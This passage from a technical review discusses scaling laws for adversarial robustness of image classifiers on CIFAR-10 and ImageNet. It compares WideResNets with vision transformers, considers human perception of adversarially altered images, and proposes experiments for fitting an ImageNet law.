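The human estimate also depends on which network the attack targets. An attack on a normally trained network fools it on almost every image, but people still recognise most of the altered images, so the same procedure would give a human accuracy close to that on unaltered images. Attacks on robust networks change what people see much more, so the estimate should fall as networks become more robust. The estimate agrees with the scaling law for one network, but it might not for others.

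The predicted plateau is no more certain than the figure it is matched with, since it shifts by several points depending on the fitting approach and the quality of the training images. Training image quality has no obvious effect on how many test images an attack can make invalid, so invalid images could explain only the shortfall that remains with perfect training images.

Part of the fitted loss floor of 0.48 may not come from wrong answers. Training used label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 91% instead of 100%. A network that did exactly this would have a loss of about 0.09 on ordinary labels even if it got every answer right.

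Even a perfect study of human vision wouldn't set a strict limit on benchmark scores, because a classifier could still label an altered horse photograph "horse" when people see a dog. This would be impossible only if the same altered image could also come from a dog photograph. But the network would have to detect traces of the horse that people miss, and nobody has shown that training can teach this.

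Invalid images may also do harm during training. In an example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step training attack made a horse look partly like a dog, but the label stayed the same. Removing such images from training and refitting the law would test whether they contribute to the floor.

The study makes it likely that AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has a limit below 100% for any classifier that classifies images as people do. It doesn't establish that the limit is 90%, or that the fitted floor measures it.

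### Changes to ImageNet images that mislead people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that small changes can also mislead people at ImageNet's resolution. They used ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad animal categories, such as dog, bird and fish. A normally trained ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained versions each guided changes to the images. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the nine categories.

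The experiment limited the Euclidean length of each change to an image, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. At length 30, changes designed with the most effective robust network stopped people from choosing the original category about 90% of the time. Changes of the same length designed with the normally trained network had little effect, and random noise of that length doesn't stop people recognising objects. Results were similar for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing time is not the main explanation.

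The robust network could also steer people towards a chosen category. At length 30, they picked the target 60% of the time. The effect first passed 10% at a length of about 9, whereas blending in a photograph of the target category required a length of about 47.

The usual ImageNet attack, at 4/255, is weaker than this. The largest change it can make has a length of 6.1, below the 9 at which steering became noticeable. At 8/255 the maximum is 12.2. If human sensitivity depends on the average change per colour value, the CIFAR-10 radius is above the threshold and the ImageNet radius is below it. That would explain the invalid images on CIFAR-10 and suggest that they are rarer on ImageNet, at least between broad categories.

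This comparison could still underestimate the problem. Gaziv and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on human sensitivity, because a network that matched human vision more closely might produce more effective changes. They used only ResNet-50, and today's billion-parameter robust networks might guide better attacks.

### What would move the ceiling on ImageNet

The smaller radius should raise the plateau. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet listed by Huang and colleagues has 70.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 but 89.7% at 2/255. The accuracy at 2/255 nearly equals the predicted plateau of 90%, so that plateau can only apply to one radius, not to the dataset as a whole.

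Higher resolution probably raises the plateau too, since a 224-pixel photograph contains details that help people recognise an object despite the attack. But a larger image also gives the attacker more room to draw a misleading pattern, because a faint pattern can be easier to see when it is spread over more pixels.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes should lower the ceiling. Turning one breed of terrier into another may take only a different ear or coat texture, a much smaller change than turning a dog into a bird. Gaziv and colleagues used nine categories, partly because most people don't know ImageNet's finer ones. The length of 9 measured for broad categories is weak evidence about pairs of similar classes.

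ImageNet's fine-grained classes may already cancel much of the benefit of its smaller radius. When trained with synthetic images, Huang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B had an accuracy of 74.4% on unaltered images, 65.3% at 2/255 and 54.3% at 4/255, ImageNet's usual radius. That 20-point drop is almost as large as the WideResNet's 23-point drop on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, twice the radius.

Label errors further lower the maximum robust accuracy because they reduce clean accuracy, which robust accuracy can't exceed. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers have close to 100% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the best normally trained ConvNeXt in Liu and colleagues' comparison reached only 86.6%, partly because of wrong or incomplete labels. To reach 90% robust accuracy on the original labels, a network would have to be more accurate under attack than that ConvNeXt is without one. Scoring with corrected labels would remove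 much of this limit.

A shortage of real images lowers the accuracy that researchers can reach in practice, though it doesn't change the ceiling for unlimited perfect data. Accuracy falls because large runs need web photographs or synthetic images, and both differ from the test set. The CIFAR-10 law may be too optimistic about such data. Its synthetic images came from generators trained on CIFAR-10, so they may resemble test images in the way that *Rethinking RobustBench* warns about.

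Given these differences, there is no reason to expect the same 90% plateau on ImageNet. The plateau is probably lower with the original labels, because of label errors and closely related classes, but it could well be higher than 90% with corrected labels and broad categories.

### Whether the law fits transformers

The CIFAR-10 law was fitted only to WideResNets, while the largest robust ImageNet networks are vision transformers. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with 50 million synthetic images. These transformers split each image into 2-by-2-pixel patches.

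The table compares AutoAttack accuracy with forecasts from the second approach's published constants. They use an FID of 1.82 and subtract one point because AutoAttack is stronger than the attack used to fit the law. The number of images shown includes repeats.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Images shown (millions) | Forecast (%) | Measured (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
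| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 100 | 69.5 | 70.7 | 1.2 |
| ViT-B, trained by Huang and colleagues | 86 | 25 | 65.0 | 66.4 | 1.4 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 100 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 3.3 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 300 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 2.7 |
| ViT-L | 304 | 100 | 69.6 | 72.2 | 2.6 |
| ViT-L | 304 | 500 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 2.9 |

The law's forecast is about one point too low for this WideResNet, as it was for Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network. Both networks trained on some real images, which the law doesn't account for. For Wu, Song and colleagues' transformers, the forecast is about three points too low. ViT-L reached 75.0%, 1.3 points more than Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, though it has fewer parameters and was shown the same number of images.

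The law predicts the gains from scaling better than the accuracies. Showing ViT-L five times as many images added 2.8 points, close to the predicted 2.5. Moving from ViT-B to ViT-L with 100 million images added 0.9 points, compared with a predicted 1.6. The ViT-B shown 25 million images has a smaller lead, which might mean that transformers benefit more from data than WideResNets do, but a different group trained that model.

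Transformers also need their own training settings. Wu, Song and colleagues found that ViT-B did best with a weight of 3 on the stability term in TRADES, while earlier work had found 5 best for WideResNets. The best share of synthetic images was 90%, compared with 80% for WideResNets. ViT-B reached 94.4% clean accuracy with the Lion optimiser but only 75.1% with SGD, which is normally used for WideResNets.

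These settings don't explain the transformers' whole lead. A weight of 5 lowered ViT-B's robust accuracy by only 0.3 points, and switching a smaller WideResNet to Lion raised its accuracy by 0.1 points. Architecture therefore probably changes the law's constants. If transformers kept their extra lead of about two points at every scale, their plateau would be higher by the same amount, but four runs are too few to tell whether the lead would last.

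The compute formula also needs a new constant. These transformers use each weight at about 256 positions in an image, compared with about 146 in a WideResNet, so training with the same number of parameters and images takes about 1.75 times the compute. The new constant alone wouldn't change how compute should be divided between parameters and images.

### Existing laws for ImageNet

No published scaling law seems to relate robust accuracy to both model size and data for adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The closest is Caballero and colleagues' curve for Xie and Yuille's ResNets, which covers only depth. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest testing their findings with vision transformers on ImageNet.

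Later work has produced suitable networks but not a set of runs designed for such a fit. The runs in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* often differ in several factors at once. The best result of Wu, Huang and colleagues provides only one point, and the rest of the curve still has to be measured.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, by Zimmerli and colleagues (2025), does fit laws to 36 models tested on ImageNet classes, but for a different kind of robustness. The attacks don't use the network's gradients and have no limit on size. They include colour shifts, geometric masks laid over the image, added objects, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change. In per cent, it follows

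$$\text{attack success rate}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

The larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the slope for size stayed nearly the same, at −12.53, but the slope for data shrank from −3.16 to −0.46. Much of the apparent benefit of data in this sample may therefore have come from model size.

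The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of only 10.3% without any adversarial training. But resistance to masks and corruptions does not predict AutoAttack accuracy, because normally trained networks can fall to zero accuracy at 4/255, as Bai and colleagues' networks did. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

Their formula can't show a plateau either. It predicts a success rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters and a negative rate beyond that, so it can't hold for all model sizes.

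The human test in the same study shows how much a ceiling depends on the attack. Six people labelled images covered by one of the strongest masks, and their accuracy stayed above 93% even when the mask was most opaque. The best model tested still misclassified about 13% of the images that people recognised, so the limit for these changes lies in the models.

### Runs that would fit an ImageNet law

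Fitting a scaling law for ImageNet requires varying model size and data separately. One design could train ViTs and ConvNeXts at six sizes from about 20 million to 600 million parameters, each on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images. This would take 48 adversarial runs, slightly more than the 40 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on their best dataset. Each run would use most images only once, with two attack steps and a fixed radius of 4/255. Researchers would need to retune the learning rate and the weight on stability as the networks grow, because poor settings at large sizes can make performance appear to plateau.

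The image source also has to stay the same across the grid. A smaller set of runs on a second source would show whether the floor depends on image quality, as it does in the CIFAR-10 law.

A law for the clean-accuracy penalty requires a standard twin for every robust network, trained on the same images. Researchers could then fit the clean error of each group separately:

$$e_{\text{std}}=\frac{A_s}{N^{\alpha_s}}+\frac{B_s}{D^{\beta_s}}+E_s,\qquad e_{\text{adv}}=\frac{A_a}{N^{\alpha_a}}+\frac{B_a}{D^{\beta_a}}+E_a$$

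*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of images, and the subscripts *s* and *a* mark the constants for standard and adversarial training. The penalty is *e*_adv − *e*_std, and it approaches *E*ₐ − *E*ₛ as *N* and *D* grow. If the error floors *E*ₐ and *E*ₛ were equal, scaling would eventually remove the penalty. If adversarial training instead multiplied every term by the same factor, the penalty would shrink only because both networks were making fewer errors.

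Researchers should repeat both fits with corrected labels. Otherwise label errors would affect both floors and make the difference between these uncertain values harder to interpret.

To test whether robust accuracy levels off, researchers would have to check the fitted curve against much larger runs that were left out of the fit. In the CIFAR-10 law, curves with and without a floor differ by only about 1.5 points at ten times the compute of the largest fitted run, and by about 3 points at a hundred times. Runs at a hundred times the compute may be impractical on ImageNet, so several held-out runs at ten times would be more realistic.

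Repeating part of the grid at radii of 2/255 and 8/255 would test whether invalid images cause the plateau. People trained to recognise the ImageNet classes would label the attacked images at each radius. If invalid images are the cause, the fitted ceiling should fall as the radius grows, by about as much as human accuracy does.
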